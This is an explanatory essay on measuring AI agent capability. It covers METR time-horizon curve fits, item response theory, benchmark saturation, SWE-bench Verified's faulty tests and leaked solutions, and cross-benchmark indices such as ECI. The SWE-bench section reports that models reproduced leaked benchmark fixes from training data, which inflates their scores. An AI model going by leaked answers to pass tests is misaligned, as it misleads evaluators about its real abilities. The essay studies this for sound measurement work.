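Hamilton (2026) tested this idea on METR's data for many models, using a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use to study how risks change over time. With h as the 50% horizon, one can write it as

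p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is Ord's formula when k is 1, but if k is below 1, the risk of failure declines as the task goes on. Gus Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. GPT-5's two published horizons alone give a k of about 0.67. These results persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-risk hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Larger models had a lower risk of failure throughout, but Hamilton found no sign that k changed with model size.

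The table shows what each curve gives for GPT-5. The logistic and Weibull curves match both published horizons, while Ord's matches only the first.

| Human time | Logistic | Constant risk (Ord) | Declining risk (Weibull, k = 0.67) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% | 80% |
| 137 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% | 20% |
| 24 hours | 13% | Under 0.1% | 4% |
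| *99% horizon* | 29 seconds | 2 minutes | 14 seconds |

METR's data are not enough to determine which of the two-parameter curves is right. Hamilton compared the curves on 14 language models, and the Weibull fitted seven better while the logistic fitted the other seven better. The two curves are almost the same in the middle but differ at the ends. Ord notes that Hamilton's fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

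The choice of curve matters much less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both METR's logistic curve and an exponential decay like Ord's to mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons.

### What else could explain the gap

An 80% horizon might be 25 minutes instead of 44 because agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. That would be encouraging, since it would suggest that they recover from mistakes, but the shorter horizon could have several other causes.

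The pattern could be chance for GPT-5, since 44 minutes is well inside the interval of 8 to 65 minutes, but chance is a poor explanation for the same pattern in every model.

A better candidate explanation is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose that GPT-5 has a half-life of 36 minutes on half of the tasks and 22 hours on the other half, with a constant risk of failure within each group. At 25 minutes, it would succeed on 62% of the hard tasks and 99% of the easy ones, an average of 80%. At 137 minutes, it would succeed on 7% and 93%, an average of 50%. This mixture reproduces both of METR's horizons even though the risk never declines during a task. The risk appears to decline because the successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easy group.

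This explanation fits the finding that in most sets of repeated runs, every run has the same result, which also suggests large differences between tasks of equal length. It is hard to test against the alternative that risk declines during a task, because METR's data contain only the final result of each run. Ord and Hamilton therefore had to infer how risk changes during a task by comparing tasks of different lengths. A direct test would need a record of when, in each failed run, the agent made the mistake it never recovered from.

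Errors in the human times would also flatten the curve. If a task recorded as taking 20 minutes really takes two hours, an agent's failures on it will look like failures on a short task. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its estimates for tasks without measured times are within a factor of four. To estimate the effect on horizons, Barry added more noise to the human times in simulated datasets and extrapolated from the resulting changes back to zero noise. The results suggest that 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% higher, though anything from 0% to 50% is plausible. GPT-5's 80% horizon would then be about 30 minutes, or at most about 38.

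Two features of METR's fitting method can lower 80% horizons. First, failures on very easy tasks can have this effect when the method fits a logistic curve. In Barry's comparison, reasonable alternatives to that curve raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, which would be enough to close GPT-5's gap by itself. Second, METR's software mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered 80% horizons. METR corrected this mistake in March 2026, after it had published GPT-5's figure of 25 minutes.

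Hamilton also found a much lower k for people than for the models, about 0.37. This would mean that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, and Hamilton suggests that they correct their errors better. But METR's payment scheme gave struggling baseliners a reason to quit early, which would produce the same pattern. The human curve also combines people of different abilities, which has the same effect as combining tasks of different difficulty.

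There is therefore good evidence that success rates fall more slowly with task length than Ord's original formula implies, but weak evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

### Item response theory

All of these curves assume that longer tasks are harder for AI in a regular way. One can check this by estimating each task's difficulty for AI without using the human times, then comparing the estimates with those times.

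The standard tool comes from educational testing and is called item response theory. It gives each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and relates them by a formula such as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ability − difficulty)))

Neither the students' abilities nor the questions' difficulties are known at the start. A question is hard if able students get it wrong, so judging difficulty requires knowing ability, and the reverse is also true. The method therefore estimates both together, by finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. The scale has no natural unit, so an ability of 1.3 is meaningful only relative to other abilities and difficulties.

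METR's curve has the same form, with log₂ h as the agent's ability and log₂ t as the task's difficulty. But METR gets the difficulties by timing people, and estimates only the agent's ability and slope. Kwa and colleagues chose this method partly because it gives results in hours. It also lets them fit each agent separately, whereas in item response theory a new test taker can change the estimated difficulties and therefore everyone else's estimated ability. However, METR has to assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount.

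### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. Its slope could vary, but the curve could never go down. They used the same spline for all AIs, so it shows how human time converts into difficulty for AI in general.

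They fitted two versions, the simpler of which only swapped in the spline. The fuller one used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty, which could fall above or below the spline because of the task itself or its family. It also accounted for similarity between repeated runs, so six identical results would not count as six independent pieces of evidence.

The spline was close to a straight line except in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that took people ten times as long was hardly any harder for AI.

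A more flexible curve will always fit existing data better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested whether theirs also made better predictions. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group using a fit to the other four. They compared both versions with a logistic curve with one slope for all AIs, the variant that did best in Barry's tests. Both versions had better average scores on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly GPT-4-era models. For most individual AIs, the difference was too uncertain to show an improvement, and for the strongest ones all three methods gave nearly the same curve.

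### Reading the chart

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first is a much smaller step in ability. Where difficulty barely rises with task length, a slightly better AI can have a much longer time horizon, because a small improvement can bring it to a 50% success rate on much longer tasks.

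Some invented slopes show how large the difference could be. If two AIs' horizons each grow tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, their improvements look identical on the chart. But if each doubling of human time reduces the log of the odds of success by 0.56 for the first AI, its chance of completing tasks at its old horizon rises from 50% to 87%. If each doubling reduces it by only 0.1 for the second AI, that chance rises from 50% to 58%.

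This mainly affects how to read the part of the chart around GPT-4. The 50% horizons of recent models are far above 30 minutes, where the relationship is steeper. Their 80% horizons may be less reliable. GPT-5's is 25 minutes, which is inside the flat stretch, so a small change in its success rate could move its 80% horizon by many minutes. That is another reason not to read much into the gap between 25 and 44 minutes.

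The overall trend is less vulnerable. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, and the fitting method never uses release dates. Unexpectedly, the abilities from their fuller model, once stretched and shifted to METR's scale, were almost identical to METR's published time horizons, a closer match than that of their own corrected time horizons. METR's straight-line assumption is wrong between 2 and 30 minutes, but it is close enough across the whole suite to give a good measure of ability. The chart may therefore be more reliable for comparing how capable models are than for estimating how many minutes of human work each one can do.

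Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing time horizons with two diagnostic plots. The first plots each task's estimated difficulty for AI against its human time, with the spline drawn through the points. Human time predicts difficulty well where the spline is steep compared with the scatter of the points. Where the spline is flat, readers should not interpret a longer horizon as a large improvement.

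The second plot shows the chance of success at seven fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, for models in order of release. If the lines are well separated, task length makes a real difference to whether an AI succeeds. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes are close together. An AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon at any of the seven lengths.

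Both plots use METR's recorded human times without correction, so they can't show whether tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard or whether the time people spend reading instructions has obscured the differences between them. If METR added tasks longer than its current maximum of 30 hours, the plots would show any new flat or steep stretch. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship will continue beyond that point, and a logistic fit alone would not reveal a change.

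## Recognising when a task suite has stopped working

METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours. In early 2026 the best agents began to complete many of them, and METR could no longer tell how far the agents' abilities extended. This is called saturation, and it is the best-known of the ways a fixed set of tasks can go out of date.

| What has gone wrong | How to recognise it |
| --- | --- |
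| The best systems solve nearly everything | Their scores bunch together near the maximum, or the upper end of a time horizon's confidence interval shoots up |
| Answers have leaked into training data | Models give details of a solution that nothing in the task reveals, or do much better on public tasks than on private ones |
| Developers have optimised for the benchmark | Scores rise faster than on similar tasks that developers haven't trained models for |
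| The remaining failures are faulty tasks | Progress stalls, and experts who review the failures find tests that reject correct work |
| New scaffolds break the benchmark's assumptions | The same model gets a different score after a change of software |
| Comparison with people has become too slow or costly | Estimates replace measured human times, and people decline to take part |

### Reading the signs

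MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, became saturated, as benchmarks usually do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. The leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so the differences between them could be noise, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

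Apparent signs of a leak can have other causes. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell sharply without METR's public tasks, while most models' horizons change by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6 also succeeded every time on a public RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. However, METR (2026) found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks, which are about optimising programs and models, and the model was also unusually good at other optimisation tasks. METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a model's time horizon.

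Developers can optimise for a benchmark without seeing its answers. If a program can grade a task, a developer can train a model on similar tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that pass. METR (2026) explained in notes on the limits of time horizons that evaluators who want gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance have to make them more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard. The skills that models learn from this training may be real, but the benchmark becomes a worse measure of how well they do work that can't be graded automatically.

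To check whether new software has changed the scores, an evaluator can run the same models on the same tasks in the old and new software. METR did this when it moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. These differences are within the confidence intervals, but a more sensitive task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR thinks Vivaria's scaffold and prompts suited those two models slightly better.

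Comparing agents with humans becomes expensive as tasks get longer. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $640,000. Each attempt would take four weeks of full-time work, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. In METR's study of how much AI speeds up developers, some developers held back the work they expected AI to speed up most, and many now run agents on several jobs at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one job took. METR now considers the study's method unreliable.

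### Why the upper end fails first

To put an upper limit on an agent's time horizon, an evaluator needs tasks that the agent usually fails. These are the longest tasks, and they are also the scarcest. Only five of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people 16 hours or more.

Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 50% on tasks of about 20 hours, and the suite contains five of them. With one run per task, the standard error, or typical size of the error due to chance, is

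√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5) ≈ 0.22

The measured success rate will therefore often be 22 percentage points too high or too low. If the logistic curve has a typical slope of 0.6, an error of that size changes the estimated time horizon by a factor of about three. An evaluator with only these five tasks could easily estimate a 20-hour horizon as 7 or 60 hours.

Running the agent again on the same five tasks hardly helps, because the main uncertainty is about whether these particular tasks happen to suit it. If tasks divide into thirds as they did for GPT-5 (always solved, never solved and mixed), and each mixed task has a 50% chance of success per run, the standard error for n tasks with r runs each is

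√((1/6 + 1/(12r)) / n)

The 1/6 is the variation between tasks, which more runs can't reduce.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 22 points |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 19 points |
| 5 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 18 points |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9 points |

Thirty runs provide far more information when they cover 30 different tasks than when they repeat the same five. But writing 25 more 20-hour tasks, and finding people to time on them, costs much more than rerunning the existing ones.

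With so few long tasks, agents with very different horizons can get similar scores. With the same slope, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 45% chance of success on a 20-hour task, and one with a 64-hour horizon has a 73% chance. That 28-point difference is not much larger than the error in either score. Running both agents on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more reliable, because an unusually easy task tends to raise both scores.

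METR also fits its curve to the many shorter tasks, which makes the result more stable. But the top of the curve depends on its assumed shape, because there is little data there to correct it.

### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

On 20 February 2026, METR published its first time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. After METR corrected a mistake in its software on 3 March, the estimate fell to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals for earlier models on the same suite had been much more evenly balanced around their estimates.

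| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate divided by lower end | Upper end divided by estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

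The lower end of the range stayed about as close to the estimate as before, while the upper end moved further from it. METR still had plenty of tasks that could show Opus 4.6 was better than a 3-hour model, but very few that could show it was worse than a 60-hour one. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

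The mistake was a leftover penalty on steep curves, a common statistical device called regularisation. METR's software was supposed to choose the horizon and slope that best fitted the results. Instead it maximised

10 × fit − b²

where "fit" is the weighted sum that METR uses to compare a curve with the data, and b is the slope. The penalty b² made every curve a little shallower. For a weak model this tended to lower the 50% horizon, and models in the middle of the range were less affected. For a strong model it raised the horizon. Most of the data for such a model are successes on shorter tasks, and a shallower curve through those successes takes longer to come down to 50%. There were too few longer tasks to pull it back. METR fixed the problem by replacing the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

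A mistake this small would have been hard to notice while the best models were in the middle of the suite.

Errors in the human times also matter more for the longest tasks. When measurements are noisy, the most extreme ones tend to be exaggerated, so METR's longest recorded times are probably too long. Barry treated every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. When he tried to remove the noise statistically, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, though he couldn't rule out a correction anywhere from 0% to 60%. Most of that range is within the published interval, but a 60% correction would give 4.8 hours, slightly below the interval's lower end.

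On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more. The suite had only five tasks of that length, so METR couldn't tell how much longer the horizon was. The same day, just over three months after introducing Time Horizon 1.1, METR added a notice to its measurements page that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

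In June, METR tried a quicker way to find an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities, running the model on only 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. If the model had failed most of them, METR could have stopped there. But Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR (2026) reported that it could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities with these tasks. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

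### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified went out of date for different reasons. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. Its solution has to pass tests that the old code fails, and tests that check that the rest of the program still works. The agent can't see any of these tests.

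Some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct fixes, and some of its problem descriptions were too vague. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. These 500 became SWE-bench Verified, and for the next year and a half developers routinely reported scores on it when they released a model.

Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* in February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

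They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests tried to import a function called get_annotation, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't mention. In one case the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The description covered one of them and the tests covered all three.
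- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies to only part of the benchmark, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to the whole. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect agent would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a new setting called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had such a setting. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement in the best score over six months.

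OpenAI then tested three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for leaked benchmark material. It gave GPT-5 the problems and their solutions, and up to 15 turns to draw this material out of each model. A second model judged the replies, and another check made sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. All three models could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions, and Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

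The audit covered only problems that a strong model had trouble with, so it would have missed tests that were too easy to pass. It also doesn't include an estimate of how many points the leaks added to each model's score, so nobody can correct the old scores. Still, the evidence is strong enough to justify ignoring a difference of two or three points between models near 80%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder leaks, as a replacement. That benchmark needed repairs too, and when Dan and colleagues tested a repaired version, their stronger models already nearly saturated it.

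### Saturated or faulty

A benchmark is saturated when too few of its tasks are hard enough for the best systems. Its tasks can all be good, and it can still measure weaker systems accurately. METR's suite is mostly in this position. It can't determine Mythos Preview's time horizon, but it can still measure a model with a two-hour horizon because it has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. A faulty benchmark, by contrast, gives wrong results for some tasks, however strong the system is, and can do so from its release.

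Saturation and faulty tasks are easy to confuse because both make scores level off. Suppose that 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are impossible and no solutions have leaked. An agent that goes from solving 95% of the sound problems to solving 99% has cut its failures on them by four fifths. But its overall score rises from 79.4% to 82.8%, which makes it look as if progress has stopped.

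Experts can examine the remaining failures to tell whether they come from the agent's limits or from faulty tests. If the tasks are sound, the failures show what the agent can't yet do, and the evaluator should add harder tasks. If the tests are wrong, the evaluator has to repair or remove them, and adding harder tasks with similar tests would only add more faults.

Faulty tasks also matter more as agents' scores rise. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, they account for a tenth of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, and half the failures of one that scores 90%. A benchmark can therefore be good enough for several years and then become useless, even though its tasks haven't changed.

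### What a saturated test can still support

A saturated test can still give a lower bound on what an agent can do. METR's suite had 19 software tasks with estimated human times of more than eight hours, according to Cotra, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. If those successes were genuine, they show that the agent can do some work of this length, whatever limits are later found in the suite.

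The test also remains useful for weaker or cheaper models, and for noticing when something breaks. If a model that usually scores 95% scores 70% in a new scaffold, something is probably wrong with the scaffold.

A task suite that has run out of difficult tasks can't show that a model is too weak to do something, and many safety decisions require that evidence. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the model's mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success in an open-ended research task, as well as on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. This is a reasonable judgement, but a suite without harder tasks couldn't have measured the model's limit.

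A saturated test also cannot show that progress has sped up. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about five hours to 12. That implies a doubling time of about two months, much faster than the earlier trend. But keeping Opus 4.5 at five hours and moving Opus 4.6 to either end of its interval gives doubling times from three weeks to more than two years. The true uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because the two models' errors are related, but it is still far too large to establish an acceleration from this pair. Missing human times also have to be estimated, and METR notes that a consistent error in the estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025 as well.

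Claims that progress has stopped are just as weak. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points, while METR's highest time horizon rose from 3.6 hours to about 12. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was well above GPT-5's estimate. Someone who followed only SWE-bench Verified would have seen a slowdown that came largely from the benchmark.

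Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that saying AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. No measure of AI capability has this property, so a bend in a curve might only reflect the choice of scale. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that equal distances on METR's chart can be unequal steps in ability supports this point. But the objection doesn't rule out narrower claims. The time horizon is measured in hours of human work, so an evaluator with enough long tasks could tell whether it is doubling faster than before without knowing how much "capability" an hour represents.

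For now, the better evidence of a speed-up comes from other sources. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which had a short record. Developers have trained models heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November assessment of progress at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The range is wide, but even its low end implies a speed-up, whereas the interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with no change.

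## Extending the scale beyond the old tasks

When a suite becomes too easy, evaluators can write harder tasks, but making scores on the new tasks comparable with scores on the old ones is more difficult. If the scores aren't comparable, evaluators can't use them to tell whether a new model is better than last year's.

Time horizons also depend on the population of tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian's definition makes clear. The same agent has a different horizon on a different population, even though an hour of human work sounds like the same thing in any suite. This is partly why GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR enlarged its suite in January 2026.

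### Longer tasks

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added new tasks, known as TH2. According to Newsroom America, METR estimates that these tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more of them are open-ended. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models for capabilities that could speed up AI research. They found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR also fitted a separate statistical model, which it calls MCI, alongside the time horizons.

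Long tasks need difficulty ratings, but paying several people to finish each one soon becomes impractical, and experts' guesses are unreliable. Timing people on separate parts of a task and adding up the times works badly for the tasks METR most wants, such as debugging a complex system, because those tasks can't be split into independent parts.

A cheaper option is to estimate a new task's difficulty from the results of agents whose horizons are already known. The evaluator can use the same formula that converts a 50% horizon into a horizon at another success rate, entering the agent's success rate on the new task to get the task's length. An agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 that succeeds 20% of the time would put the task at about 20 hours. The estimate is very noisy, however. One success in six runs gives 26 hours, and two in six gives 9. If no agent ever succeeds, the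 evaluator learns only that the task is hard. The estimate also measures difficulty for AI, even though it is expressed in hours, so a task that people finish quickly but agents often fail would get a long rating.

Evaluators can use agents with known horizons to check whether the old and new tasks fit on one scale. An agent with a 12-hour horizon on the old suite should complete about half of its runs on new tasks rated at 12 hours. If it completes only 30%, then at the same slope the new tasks are as hard for it as old tasks 2.7 times as long. Either the new tasks' rated human times are too short, or the tasks are a harder kind of work. The evaluator can then correct the ratings or report the two kinds of task separately, but should not simply pool them.

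The choice of tasks matters more as tasks get longer. Cotra noted in March 2026 that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler. These jobs would take a person weeks or months, but they have unusually exact specifications. She thought METR might struggle to create new software tasks that resembled its old ones and were still hard enough.

METR acknowledged in January that its task distribution was not well defined, so different reasonable ways of extending it could produce quite different trends. For example, an agent might complete 80% of month-long tasks with exact specifications and 10% of open-ended ones. If three quarters of a suite's month-long tasks are exactly specified, the agent succeeds on 62.5% of them, and its 50% horizon is longer than a month. If only half are, it succeeds on 45%, and its horizon is shorter than a month. METR added that most months-long human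 tasks involve collaboration, while all of its tasks are self-contained. A horizon of several months on self-contained tasks would therefore leave out much of what people do in that time.

### Linking benchmarks through shared models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) extends the scale by combining existing scores from about 40 benchmarks and about 200 models, without writing any tasks or running any models. Epoch AI maintains the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

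The method gives each model one number for its capability, like a chess player's Elo rating. Each benchmark gets a difficulty on the same scale and a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Apart from correct guesses, a model's score depends on its capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope through the formula from item response theory, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single question. A model far below the benchmark's difficulty scores about what it would get by guessing, and a model far above it scores close to 100%, so the benchmark can distinguish between models only in the middle range.

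Each benchmark therefore covers a short stretch of the scale. Models tested on two benchmarks let us connect the two stretches. Suppose an old model was tested only on benchmark A and the newest model only on benchmark B, but two models released in between were tested on both. For simplicity, assume both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| Model | Score on test A | Score on test B | Estimated capability |
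| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 27% | Not taken | −1 |
| Bridging model 1 | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Bridging model 2 | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Newest model | Not taken | 73% | 4 |

We set the difficulty of test A to 0 to fix the scale's starting point. With a slope of 1, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals capability minus difficulty, C − D. A score of 73% means odds of about 2.7 to 1, whose logarithm is 1, so bridging model 1 has a capability of 1. The same calculation gives bridging model 2 a capability of 2 and the old model a capability of −1.

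Bridging model 1 scored 12% on test B, which corresponds to log-odds of −2. Its capability is 1, so test B's difficulty must be 3. Bridging model 2 gives the same difficulty, since its score of 27% corresponds to −1 and its capability is 2. The newest model scored 73%, which puts its capability one unit above test B's difficulty, at 4. That is five units above the old model's capability, although the two models never took the same test. The formula also predicts that the newest model would score 98% on test A, so running it there would reveal little.

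The comparison depends entirely on the bridging models. Suppose their developers had trained them on problems like those in test A, which raised both models' capabilities by one unit on that test but not on test B. Their true capabilities would be 0 and 1, the difficulty of test B would be 2, and the newest model would be at 3 instead of 4. The two bridging models would still give matching estimates of test B's difficulty, so these scores would not reveal the mistake.

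Errors also build up along a chain of links. If each link is typically off by 0.3 units and the errors are independent, a chain of four will typically be off by 0.6, which is as much as the best models improve in a year on the scale that Ho and colleagues used. Real data are usually better than a single chain, because many models are tested on several benchmarks. But Epoch AI found that its study of acceleration was limited mainly by a shortage of benchmarks covering a large enough range of model releases.

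Linking takes very little work because it reuses published results, but those results have all the faults of the original benchmarks. Evaluators may have used different scaffolds and budgets, and developers may have optimised for some of the tests. Linking also can't extend the scale past the hardest benchmark. If the newest model scores nearly 100% on every test, linking can't determine how far its capability exceeds them.

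*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) changed how Epoch AI calculates the index to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to the possible values of each unknown number. Epoch can therefore compare two AI models directly, for example by calculating the probability that one is more capable than the other. This is more informative than checking whether their separate uncertainty intervals overlap, because the errors in the two estimates are often related.

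### What a point on the index means

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A gain of 0.6 units raises a model's score from 50% to 65% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and from 50% to 86% on one with a slope of 3. A model that already scores 95% on the first benchmark would reach only 97%. A gain on the index therefore predicts how scores on many tests will change, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of extra tasks or a fixed amount of work.

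The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. It therefore makes no sense to call a model with an index of 4 twice as capable as one with an index of 2.

Comparing rates of progress makes more sense, because doubling every number on the scale doubles both the old rate and the new one, so their ratio stays the same. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months, though they tested only the simple case where the speed-up happens all at once.

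Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy already depends on such a comparison, namely whether progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research. METR's assessment of Anthropic reported the speed-up measured on AECI, an internal version of the index.

Lewis's objection about units applies even to a claim that progress has doubled. If an S-curve fits the scores well, that is some reason to use its units, but it can't show that a step from 1 to 2 is as large as a step from 3 to 4 in any sense that matters to a researcher.

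Another assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* tested whether this holds for individual questions, using a version of item response theory that allows several abilities. It analysed the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks of reasoning and safety. It found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety, without using information about which benchmark was meant to test which.

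Some benchmarks measure something other than their labels suggest. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, depended much more on reasoning than on safety. Models that reasoned better scored lower on WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge and rewards models for not providing it. An index that treated every higher score as a sign of greater capability would rate the best reasoners lower because of their WMDP results. The ECI would have a similar problem if a developer improved its models' programming but not their medical knowledge, because it would give one average gain for both.

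### Converting an index into hours

An index can rank models whose time horizons nobody can measure. One way to convert the index into hours would be to fit a line to the models that have both an index score and a measured horizon, then extend it to newer models.

Suppose a model with an index of 1.0 has a one-hour horizon and a model with an index of 1.6 has a four-hour horizon. Each 0.6 units then corresponds to two doublings of the horizon, so a model with an index of 2.8 would have a horizon of 64 hours. If the newer models gained only one and a half doublings for each 0.6 units, that horizon would be 32 hours. The measured horizons are noisy enough that either rate could fit the data.

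The converted figure is also harder to understand than a measured time horizon. A measured horizon of two hours rests on an agent's results on tasks that take people about two hours. The 64-hour figure could be produced without any agent attempting a 64-hour task or any person finishing one. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the linking method doesn't assume any relationship between task length and performance, so anyone making the conversion has to assume one, at the task lengths where there is the least evidence for it.

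METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of economically valuable work, so a score on a general index may correspond to a different number of hours for each kind. A high score also doesn't mean that a model's work is good enough to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither of the two models at the top of the ECI met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

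### Tasks with no maximum score

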